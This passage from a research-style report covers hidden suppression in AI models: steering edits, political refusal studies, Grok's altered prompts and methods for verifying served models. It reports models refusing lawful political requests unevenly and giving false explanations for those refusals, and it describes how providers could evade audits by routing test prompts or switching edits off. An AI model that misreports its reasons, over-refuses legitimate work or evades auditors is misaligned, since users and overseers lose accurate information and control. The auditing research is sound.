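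In Qwen3-8B, the edit stopped the refusals but damaged the model's factual accuracy. Across the strengths tested, 39% of the answers named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing political sensitivity together with knowledge of the events. The large overshoot may have contributed, although subtracting a direction for safety refusals never led the model to name a wrong event.

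Cyberey and Evans's work on skipped reasoning in DeepSeek's smaller models also showed that steering can bring out withheld content. Frank's results give auditors reason for caution when they try this on an unfamiliar model, because a wrong answer after such an edit doesn't show that the model lacked the right one. Auditors also can't reuse a direction found in another model. Qwen3-8B's direction was almost at right angles to GLM-4's and had no noticeable effect on GLM-4's refusals.

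### Why counting refusals can mislead

Refusals are easy to count because they usually contain a stock phrase. Pan and Xu searched short answers for words such as "sorry" and "I cannot", and the results agreed with human and AI judgments more than 90% of the time. But this search would miss the answer that invented a Japanese scientist and the one that left out the Great Firewall, because neither contains such a phrase.

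Frank's human reviewers read 128 answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 from each of four models. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that fell into each category. An answer can belong to more than one category.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Wrong facts | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 94 | 12 | 22 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0 | 78 | 41 | 34 | 0 |
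| GLM-4-9B | 88 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Phi-4-mini | 34 | 9 | 59 | 19 | 0 |

A tester who counted only refusals would have flagged only GLM-4 as censored, even though it was the most accurate of the four models. Two human raters agreed well on which answers were propaganda but much less on which were evasive, so the evasion figures are the least certain.

The behaviour also depended on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but refused 3 of 16 in Chinese, on subjects including Tiananmen and Hong Kong. An audit conducted only in English would have missed these refusals.

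Alibaba's Qwen models may have moved away from refusing over time. An AI judge scored their answers in Chinese, excluding refusals, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party talking points). Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, refused 1 of 16 questions and scored 4.33. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 4 and scored 4.83. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and scored 5.00, although the judge also considered two of the larger model's answers, both short scripts, close to refusals. On matched questions about events elsewhere, such as the Kent State shootings, every model scored about 1.

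The trend rests on a handful of models and 16 questions, and refusals rose before they fell. The judge is also unreliable. In another part of the study, a human reviewer agreed with only 14 of the 43 answers it labelled as evasive. However, the China Media Project (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Qwen3. It found that Alibaba had trained the models both to refuse and to give positive information about anything related to China. It connects this with a long-standing official policy of promoting preferred stories and deleting unwanted ones.

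Small question sets can also make a model appear to suppress a topic when it doesn't. Frank tested whether 46 models censored questions about China more often than matched questions about other countries. With eight questions of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the China questions 88 percentage points more often. With 32 of each kind, the difference was 9 points. Baidu's Ernie censored the China questions 50 points less often in the smaller test but 74 points more often in the larger one. In the larger test, 29 of the 38 models with usable data showed little or no difference, including the leading Western models that Frank tested. One exception was Amazon's Nova, which had an unexplained gap of 38 points.

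### Leading models and criticism of governments

Frank's Western models passed because they answered questions about China freely, but they can behave differently when a user asks for help criticising a government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in March 2026 on ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A trust that Meta funded pays for the Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions.

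The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it named four targets: an office, a person, an institution and the government in general. It sent each model seven requests about each target, five times each. Two of the seven were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for content about violence. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. Technical failures reduced the planned 14,000 responses to 13,524.

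On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board also counted flattering or neutral flyers and poems as refusals, so its rates include some evasion that a search for stock phrases would miss. The table gives the rates, in percent, for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
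|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

The two Gemini models behaved very differently despite coming from the same company, so the pattern doesn't follow simply from a company's nationality or general policy. It doesn't follow the law exactly either, since Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, mainly because Anthropic's models often refused requests about its leaders.

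The other requests produced no such gap. For both groups of places, the models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time and refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence. A tester who asked only for opinions would therefore have missed the most uneven treatment. Most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found something similar in Chinese-developed models, which were more likely to refuse to help mobilise people than to express a political position, even when the activity was lawful and supported the government.

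When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments in the permissive places, but also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive ones. The reasons given against protesting mentioned risk in 57% of the responses about restrictive places, compared with 12% for permissive places. DeepSeek's models were more one-sided about their home country. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave on China's leaders and institutions favoured them.

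The models' explanations for their refusals were often false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey and said it couldn't create such material about political figures from any country. Yet it made flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles all five times. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's laws against insulting the king, although the request came from Australia. Asking for the reason behind a refusal could therefore mislead an auditor about the rules the model follows.

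The Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study but reported no immediate replies (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*), so the article includes no explanation from them for the differences.

### Intended and accidental suppression

The Oversight Board could not determine whether anyone had intended the uneven treatment. It lists as possible causes biases in the training data, the combined effects of alignment training, deliberate restrictions, or some mixture of these. A developer might produce the same result without meaning to protect any government, by training a model to avoid putting users in danger. Protesters face greater danger in places that jail critics, so the model would help critics of those governments less.

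Experiments show that topic suppression can also arise by accident from training data. In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, American university researchers further trained a model on state-scripted Chinese text. After 64,000 examples, according to Fortune (2026), it described China as democratic and used the Party's term, "people's democracy". The baseline model called China an autocracy. The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answers were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English answers 68.8% of the time.

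The training experiment shows that training on state media can slant a model. The comparison of languages shows that a commercial model has a slant, but not where it came from. Tang reports that the researchers found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots, though they expect attempts. A developer who never thought about Chinese politics could therefore release a model that favours the Chinese government in one language, by training on whatever text was available.

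Some answers that look like suppression only reflect ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its count of refusals about political figures includes answers in which a model said it didn't know the person. The study also found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for these results, because a model should know most about its developer's home country and in its developer's language.

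Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the model. China's regulator has published some. Pan and Xu quote its account of a 2025 campaign in which companies strengthened their filters and blocked politically sensitive content more accurately. The account describes changes to data sources and filters but doesn't mention edits to internal features.

Finding a feature edit wouldn't show what the editor intended either, because edits can have side effects, as Anthropic saw in Claude 3 Sonnet. If an edit to the library's chatbot suppressed arguments about job losses, the editor might have been targeting those arguments or something related, such as alarming claims about the economy. An auditor would need the editor's records, or tests on related subjects, to tell which.

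### Grok's altered instructions

In 2025, the causes of several political interventions in xAI's chatbot Grok became public. In February, users who asked Grok 3 for its instructions found a line directing it to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

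In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company then started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that outsiders could read them and track changes.

When Grok posted antisemitic comments in July, its published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted that line. It later attributed the episode to other instructions that an update had added in a separate part of the software, and it quoted some of them. The published prompt therefore lacked some of the instructions that influenced Grok's answers, but those instructions were still text that the company could find.

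The February case is the closest of these to the library's chatbot, because the instruction removed one side of a dispute and left the topic in place. Users could expose the instruction because it was in the text Grok received, so Grok could repeat it. If the employee had instead subtracted a feature for that criticism, users would have had to notice that certain sources never appeared in the answers.

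In May, by contrast, people noticed the answers first. A feature edit that pushed the same claim into unrelated conversations would have been just as obvious, as it was with Golden Gate Claude. But xAI could trace the answers to a changed prompt and publish the corrected text. After a feature edit, it would have had to find and disclose altered weights or a few lines of serving code.

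## Checking that the model in service is the one examined

An audit covers one set of weights, run by one piece of software at one time, while users get whatever the provider serves later. Suppose an auditor examines the library's chatbot in March and finds no edit. In April, the supplier adds a few lines of code that subtract the direction for job losses. The audit report no longer describes the model that readers use. The supplier could also leave the edit off for the auditor's account and switch it on for everyone else. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes a service that steers some users more strongly than others, depending on how receptive they seem. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that any provider does this.

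Providers also change their services for ordinary reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then reversed it within four days. The model's name didn't change either time. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) tested how consistently a model name refers to the same system. Over two months, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, and recorded the code that OpenAI attaches to a response to identify its server configuration. They found between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of the responses for a name. Even dated names, which OpenAI documents as fixed versions, varied this much. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what the code covers, so a new code doesn't necessarily mean different answers.

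### Compressed models

The model in service can differ from the one examined even when the developer isn't trying to hide anything, because developers often test the full version and release a compressed one. One compression method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with between 16 bits and about 1 bit per weight, using the same prompts. The compressed versions looked safe on short tests, where they all refused about 98% of harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97% of multiple-choice questions. Ferrara also gave them 320 open-ended requests in eight languages, including one from a landlord asking about late-paying tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged.

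The results depended on which model judged the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers from the 4-bit version, 26.7% from the 2-bit version and 26.6% from the 1-bit version. Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family as the tested model, found them in 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8%. Ferrara trusts the higher figures more because a second outside judge agreed with Claude on 85% of answers in a smaller sample. Ferrara leaves open whether compression makes the model more biased, since the rate Claude found hardly changed with further compression but the rate Qwen found nearly doubled. There is firmer evidence that the short tests missed stereotypes that appeared in longer answers.

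Even the stable multiple-choice scores may not carry over to other models. According to Ferrara, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 3-bit compression turned 6% to 21% of previously unbiased answers on the same test into stereotypical ones.

Labels don't identify a compressed version precisely either. The "4-bit" Qwen model used 5.2 bits per weight, because compression software keeps some parts at higher precision. Ferrara argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, and that evaluators should name the configuration users will get.

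### The available checks

The table lists ways to compare a served model with an examined one. The last column is for a hypothetical run-time edit that acts only on questions about wages.

| Check | What the auditor needs | Would it reveal the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | A reference copy of the model | Only with prompts about wages |
| Tracking changes | Earlier measurements of the same service | Only with prompts about wages, and only if the edit came later |
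| Replaying answers | A trusted copy and the provider's random seed | Yes, in replayed answers that the edit changed |
| Hash of the weights | The file and a published hash | No |
| Hardware attestation | Special hardware at the provider | Yes, if it covers everything that can alter an answer |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof from the provider for each checked answer | Yes, in answers that triggered it, if the proof covers every step |

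### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison of answers into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, then counts how many positions in each pair of answers hold the same token. The test combines the average counts:

D = (match within the reference's answers) + (match within the service's answers) − 2 × (match between the two)

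Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and two from different sources match in 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the software shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of at least 6, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

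With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across alterations such as compression and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. A pass is weaker evidence because, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes, it applies only to the sampled prompts and doesn't certify the service.

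Ordinary retraining is often detectable even with unrelated prompts. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test detected the change in more than half of trials using continuations of Wikipedia text. A gated edit would not affect the continuations unless one of the test's 25 prompts triggered it.

A provider can also defeat the test by using a different model for only some answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, when a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers. A provider that recognises well-known test prompts can send those to the genuine model. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that such tests also wrongly flag an honest provider's change of settings as a substitution.

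Later tests are designed to make the auditor harder to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses ordinary user prompts and needs only one answer per prompt from the service. It ranks that answer among many from the reference copy, and if the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs no reference answers. It estimates the service's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, and then measures the probability the claimed model assigns to each answer.

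*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests each prompt separately and then combines the results, because a substitution may show up on only a few prompts. This method should also suit an edit to a single topic, such as wages, since averaging over all prompts would dilute the evidence from the few about that topic.

Cryptography can hide which questions an auditor has chosen. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the auditor retrieves some of the answers without revealing which. The provider therefore can't tailor its answers to the selected questions alone. But it knows that the whole set belongs to an audit, and could switch off an edit while answering it.

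### Tracking a service over time

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a statistical test can therefore only compare the service's current answers with its past ones.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made this very cheap. Their prompt is the single letter "x". They request one token of output, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average several responses and calculate:

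S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability now − mean log-probability before|

S scored 0.915 at separating changed from unchanged versions of deliberately altered models, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks with S would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older test. They could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, changes a model less and was harder to detect.

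Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's models, including a dated version of GPT-4o for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 server codes. This suggests that many new codes make little difference to the answers, although the two studies cover different periods and Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold for reporting a change.

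Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a large gateway returned probabilities. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes from text alone. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. If two tokens are almost tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, so repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and requests then return only one of them.

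An auditor needs several such prompts because, even if nothing has changed, three new samples from a two-way tie will all be the same 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). The researchers combined five prompts with three samples each and reached a score of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. They monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from one Mistral model to another.

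These prompts could reveal an edit that shifts every activation, but not one that activates only on wage questions. If the edit was already active when monitoring began, it would be part of the baseline.

Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause. Camargo proves this for edits to token scores. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.3 and the service gives it 0.1. The serving software could cause this by adding log(0.1 ÷ 0.3) to that token's score and log(0.9 ÷ 0.7) to all the others. A different model with no such software could produce the same probabilities from its weights, so no number of prompts could distinguish the two systems.

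### Replaying an answer

An auditor with a trusted copy can check individual answers more strictly. Software picks tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the provider reveals the seed, the auditor can calculate which token the trusted copy would have picked at each point.

In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched a trusted copy's choices when the provider was honest. The rest differed because of rounding on different hardware. From 300 tokens of output, the method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly, with a score above 0.999. For the library's chatbot, the auditor could replay saved answers about the minimum wage on the trusted copy. If the edit had kept the chatbot from mentioning job losses, some of its tokens should differ from the copy's choices.

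A related method needs only two tokens because the provider also sends compressed activations, but it can't replace the check on tokens. Karvonen and colleagues warn that matching activations show only that the claimed model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with the edited model, run it through the original, and submit the original's activations.

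### Hashes and hardware attestation

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its weights, the library can compute the hash of its own copy. A match shows, for practical purposes, that the files are identical. Comparing hashes would expose a weight edit made after publication, but not a run-time edit, which leaves the file unchanged. A published hash also doesn't show which file a remote server is running.

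Hardware attestation can show that the model in service is the one examined. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the machine's operator can't ordinarily read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes typical steps. The user sends a random number. The processor hashes the code and configuration in the protected area, then signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old signature.

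To cover a feature edit, the signature has to include more than the weights. Camargo proposes signing the hashes of four things with a timestamp:

R = Sign(H(weights), H(rules for changing activations or scores), H(sampling settings), H(serving code), time)

Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that the basic measurement covers only what the processor loads at the start, and that a separate log has to record files opened later. If the supplier put the wage edit in a settings file that neither the measurement nor the log covers, the attestation would still pass.

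Users also need to know what the expected hash represents. If the serving software is open source and anyone can rebuild it exactly, users can compute the hash themselves, and the weights can stay secret, identified only by a separate hash. Imamura points out that with closed software, users learn only that something with a certain hash is running. Imamura proposes running audit tools on the secret code inside a protected environment, which signs the results. A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises users to specify which audits they require. The prototype ran a security scanner, which wouldn't necessarily recognise code that subtracts a feature.

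*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link an audit to each answer the model later gives. The developer loads the weights into a protected environment, and the auditor loads the test. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record of the result with the hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, another protected environment checks that it holds the audited model, then signs the prompt, the answer and the audit result together. Because users can check this signature, a provider would find it much harder to give the auditor one model and the public another.

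Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive because it ran a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have their own protected environments. On an Nvidia H100, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of speed with one request at a time, but less than 3% with 64 at once. The larger obstacles are that the provider must take part and users must trust the chip's manufacturer. Physical attacks on the hardware are also possible.

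### Cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each checked answer, it proves that applying an agreed series of calculations to the committed weights and the input gives this output. *NanoZK* (2026) does this layer by layer, and the user's software checks the commitment against the announced model. If the server had subtracted a feature at layer 18, the later numbers would not follow from the agreed calculations, so the provider couldn't produce a valid proof. The proof has to cover every step up to the choice of token, because an edit in an uncovered step would go undetected.

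Such proofs are still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. For a 13-billion-parameter model, Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds per run, or about 18 days to prove each token of a 2,000-token answer separately. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needed 131 seconds for a 512-token text on a model of that size, but it is designed to prove how a model was trained and covers only some of the calculations.

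Spot checks take less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a method that commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server stores about a kilobyte per token, and the auditor demands full proofs for a random sample of requests that look like ordinary use. Random sampling works well against a provider that cheats often, but it could easily miss an edit that affects only a rare topic, so the auditor would do better to demand proofs for questions on suspect topics.

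A proof or an attestation can't show that the examined model was unedited. If somebody had removed the argument about job losses before the library downloaded its model, the hash would still match the published one, the attestation would pass and the proof would be valid. Schnabl and colleagues' system could attach a genuine audit score to every answer, but if the audit used a general benchmark such as MMLU, a precise weight edit might hardly have changed that score. To find such an edit, the auditor would need a version of the model from before the edit, or traces of the edit in the weights and activations.

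## What audits and disclosure rules can require

Auditors can usually get an earlier version of a closed model, or recordings of its activations, only if the provider shares them. Providers rarely have to share them just because an outsider suspects that the model's answers leave something out. Laws, contracts and companies' own decisions about disclosure therefore largely determine what the public can learn about a feature edit.

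### Why a hidden edit matters

People can allow for a slant they know about. Someone who reads about wages in a trade union's newspaper expects the union's view and can look elsewhere for the employers' side. The library's readers have no reason to expect a slant from the chatbot, and few people check what chatbots write. AI Central's *The Hidden Agenda* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, cites Anthropic research in which people accepted AI output without fact-checking it over 90% of the time. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, cites a Pew finding that people click on the sources in an AI search summary only 1% of the time.

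A hidden edit also leaves auditors with no text to quote. When users got Grok to repeat the instruction that protected Elon Musk and Donald Trump, xAI had to explain a specific sentence. If an auditor finds that the library's chatbot never mentions job losses, the only evidence is a statistical pattern, which the supplier can blame on gaps in the training data.

A single edit changes the chatbot's answers for every user at once. Suppose readers ask it about the minimum wage 10,000 times a year, and the original model would have mentioned job losses in 30% of its answers. The edit would remove the job-loss argument from about 3,000 answers a year. A librarian with the same aim would have to leave it out 3,000 times, and colleagues might still bring it up.

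### Legitimate edits and reasons for secrecy

Most researchers who develop these tools want to protect people by removing knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, deleting private data such as Social Security numbers, or stopping models from reproducing copyrighted text. Others correct outdated facts or reduce gender bias.

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of such edits confidential. An attacker who had a list of the features suppressed to block weapons knowledge would know what to restore. Naming the person whose data a developer deleted would partly defeat the deletion. Sun and colleagues showed that even releasing the weights from before and after an edit can expose its subject. A developer may also consider its method for finding features a trade secret.

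These reasons justify withholding technical details more than hiding the edit's existence. A developer could announce that it suppresses hazardous biology without publishing the features, or report how many deletion requests it has carried out without naming anyone. The reasons hardly apply to the library's chatbot, since disclosing that it leaves out an argument about wages would not make anyone less safe.

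Edits meant to make a model fairer are harder to judge. A developer who weakens a partisan direction to get balanced answers might get one-sided ones instead, as happened with some of Tam's prompts. If the developer disclosed the edit, outsiders could check its effects as well as its purpose.

### Alignment methods as a censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor’s Toolkit*, warn that alignment methods, which make models behave as people intend, can also be used for censorship. The methods can serve good or bad aims, depending on who chooses them. For example, a developer can train a model to withhold bomb-making instructions and use the same technique to make it withhold information about a historical event.

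Every alignment method suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count an application as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor contest it. Disclosure could change whether an edit meets the second condition, because users who know about a slant can object or switch to another service.

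They compare methods at three stages of a model's development and use. Filtering the training data has the deepest effect but takes enormous computing power and access to the whole training process. Later fine-tuning takes less computing power, and its effects last, though further training can undo them. System prompts and output filters take almost none and are easy to change, but they leave the model's knowledge untouched. The comparison does not include feature edits, which would not fit neatly into it. An operator can switch on a run-time edit as quickly as a system prompt, but the edit changes the model's internal computation.

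Ball and Hackemann's evidence of actual misuse involves these older methods. They cite a *Financial Times* report in which the Chinese model Yi-large produced an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replaced it with a refusal. They also cite Chinese developers who filter training data by keyword. These examples support the objection that censors don't need feature edits because they already have tools that work. Feature edits could still make suppression narrower and harder to document, but a ban on them alone would have prevented none of these cases. That is a good reason for disclosure rules to cover deliberate suppression by any method.

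Ball and Hackemann also consider the view that they exaggerate the risk. Governments that want to censor AI can ban models, as China has done with Western ones, but the people affected can see a ban. Democracies also have laws against manipulation, but Ball and Hackemann say these work only where the state can check compliance. They add that the US Constitution's protection of free speech may to some extent cover private companies that slant their own models.

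Current edits often affect neighbouring subjects or produce false statements, which gives auditors something to find. This offers only some protection, because an imperfect edit can still make an argument rarer in a model's answers, and editing methods are improving.

Interpretability research can also expose suppression. Cyberey and Evans showed this with DeepSeek's smaller models, but they could steer those models only because the weights were public. If a provider uses interpretability tools to hide a viewpoint in a closed model, outsiders can't use the same tools to find it.

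### Edited models in public repositories

Ball and Hackemann focus on governments and the companies that build models. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, worry more about people who download a model, change facts in its weights and upload it again. Free software makes this easy and cheap. After some preparatory training, one method changed ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in under seven seconds. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer to 99.8% of edited questions and 88.1% of reworded ones.

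Repositories such as Hugging Face don't check whether an uploaded model was trained the way its publisher says. Youssef and colleagues imagine a publisher who makes a model better at summarising news but also slips in edits that favour a political view. A journalist who runs the model locally for privacy could pass the slant on to people who have never used it. Anyone who noticed an error would probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

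They answer three objections. The first is that some edits have wrecked the models they changed, but later versions of ROME avoid this. The second is that most people use closed services such as ChatGPT, but employees with access to the weights could edit those models too. The third is that unedited models already contain biases and falsehoods, but many tests look for broad patterns, which a single targeted edit might not produce.

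The last answer is the most convincing, because an auditor who doesn't know the topic can miss a narrow edit even after very many prompts. The evidence for stealth is weaker when the auditor has the weights. Youssef and colleagues call the editing methods stealthy because they leave unrelated answers and general abilities largely unchanged, but the group later identified edited answers from the weights. These methods also replace facts, so their success rates don't show how well someone could remove one side of a debate.

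### The case for access beyond prompts

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than query a model. With white-box access, auditors can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and train it further, as relearning tests require. The researchers also recommend "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, internal test results and details of how the company runs the model. For a run-time edit, this access may matter more than access to the weights, because the edit is in the serving code.

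One proposal is for audit reports to state what access the auditors had. A report that finds no suppression in the library's chatbot is weak evidence if the auditors only sent general prompts, and much stronger evidence if they also inspected the serving code. Later experiments support giving auditors deeper access. In some of them, AI agents with activation data described a model's hidden training better than an agent limited to prompts.

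Developers object that weights are valuable and easy to copy, so each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. They also want to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards such as secure on-site access, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that let auditors analyse a model without downloading it. Schnabl and colleagues' protected environments go further by letting auditors test a model without seeing its weights.

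These safeguards weaken the security objection, but auditors also need some assurance that the company is showing them the system the public uses, and a mandate that covers the subject. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 agreed to let outside auditors assess their internal controls on cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. An auditor could approve all of these controls without looking for missing political arguments. The accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism.

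### What current rules would require

The table summarises how five sets of rules would treat a company that deliberately removed a viewpoint from its model's answers. The FTC's rule is only a proposal, and none of the five mentions feature edits by name.

| Rules | Would the company have to disclose the edit? | Who could check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To regulators on request, probably, for a weight edit; unclear for a run-time edit | The AI Office, using the model and its source code |
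| US federal purchasing rules | If an agency asks the right question | The agency, mainly by testing answers |
| FTC proposal | To users, if they would otherwise expect accurate answers | The FTC, by demanding documents |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody, under this law |
| China's generative AI measures | Not to the public | The regulator |

#### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The documentation must cover training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise. A weight edit made before release would probably count as a design choice. A run-time edit is less clear, because the documentation describes the model but not necessarily all the software that serves it. Developers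 must also publish a summary of their training data, which wouldn't reveal either kind of edit. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation requirement.

The Commission has stronger powers if it opens an investigation. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model directly and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. That access could be enough to find a run-time edit. But the Commission can use this power only to check compliance when documents leave this in doubt, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole.

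The company that edits a model may also have no duty to document the change. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A feature edit takes a tiny fraction of that, so if the library's supplier edited another company's model, it would probably not have to document the edit for the AI Office.

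Youssef and colleagues say that Article 15 of the Act recognises the danger of targeted malicious changes. The article protects high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, against interference by unauthorised outsiders, but it doesn't address edits that a provider makes itself.

#### US federal purchasing

An executive order of July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas, and a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB) explained how to apply it. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), an agency may ask a vendor for the system prompt, the types of output its filters restrict, and any actions that affect factual accuracy. The system prompt would not reveal a feature edit, but an honest answer about actions affecting accuracy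 could. If the agency didn't ask, the vendor might never mention the edit.

An agency would also struggle to verify the answer. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that the memo advises agencies, where practicable, not to make vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Models under free open-source licences are exempt, although OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) recommends checking them before use. The exemption covers the kind of downloaded model that Youssef and colleagues worry about.

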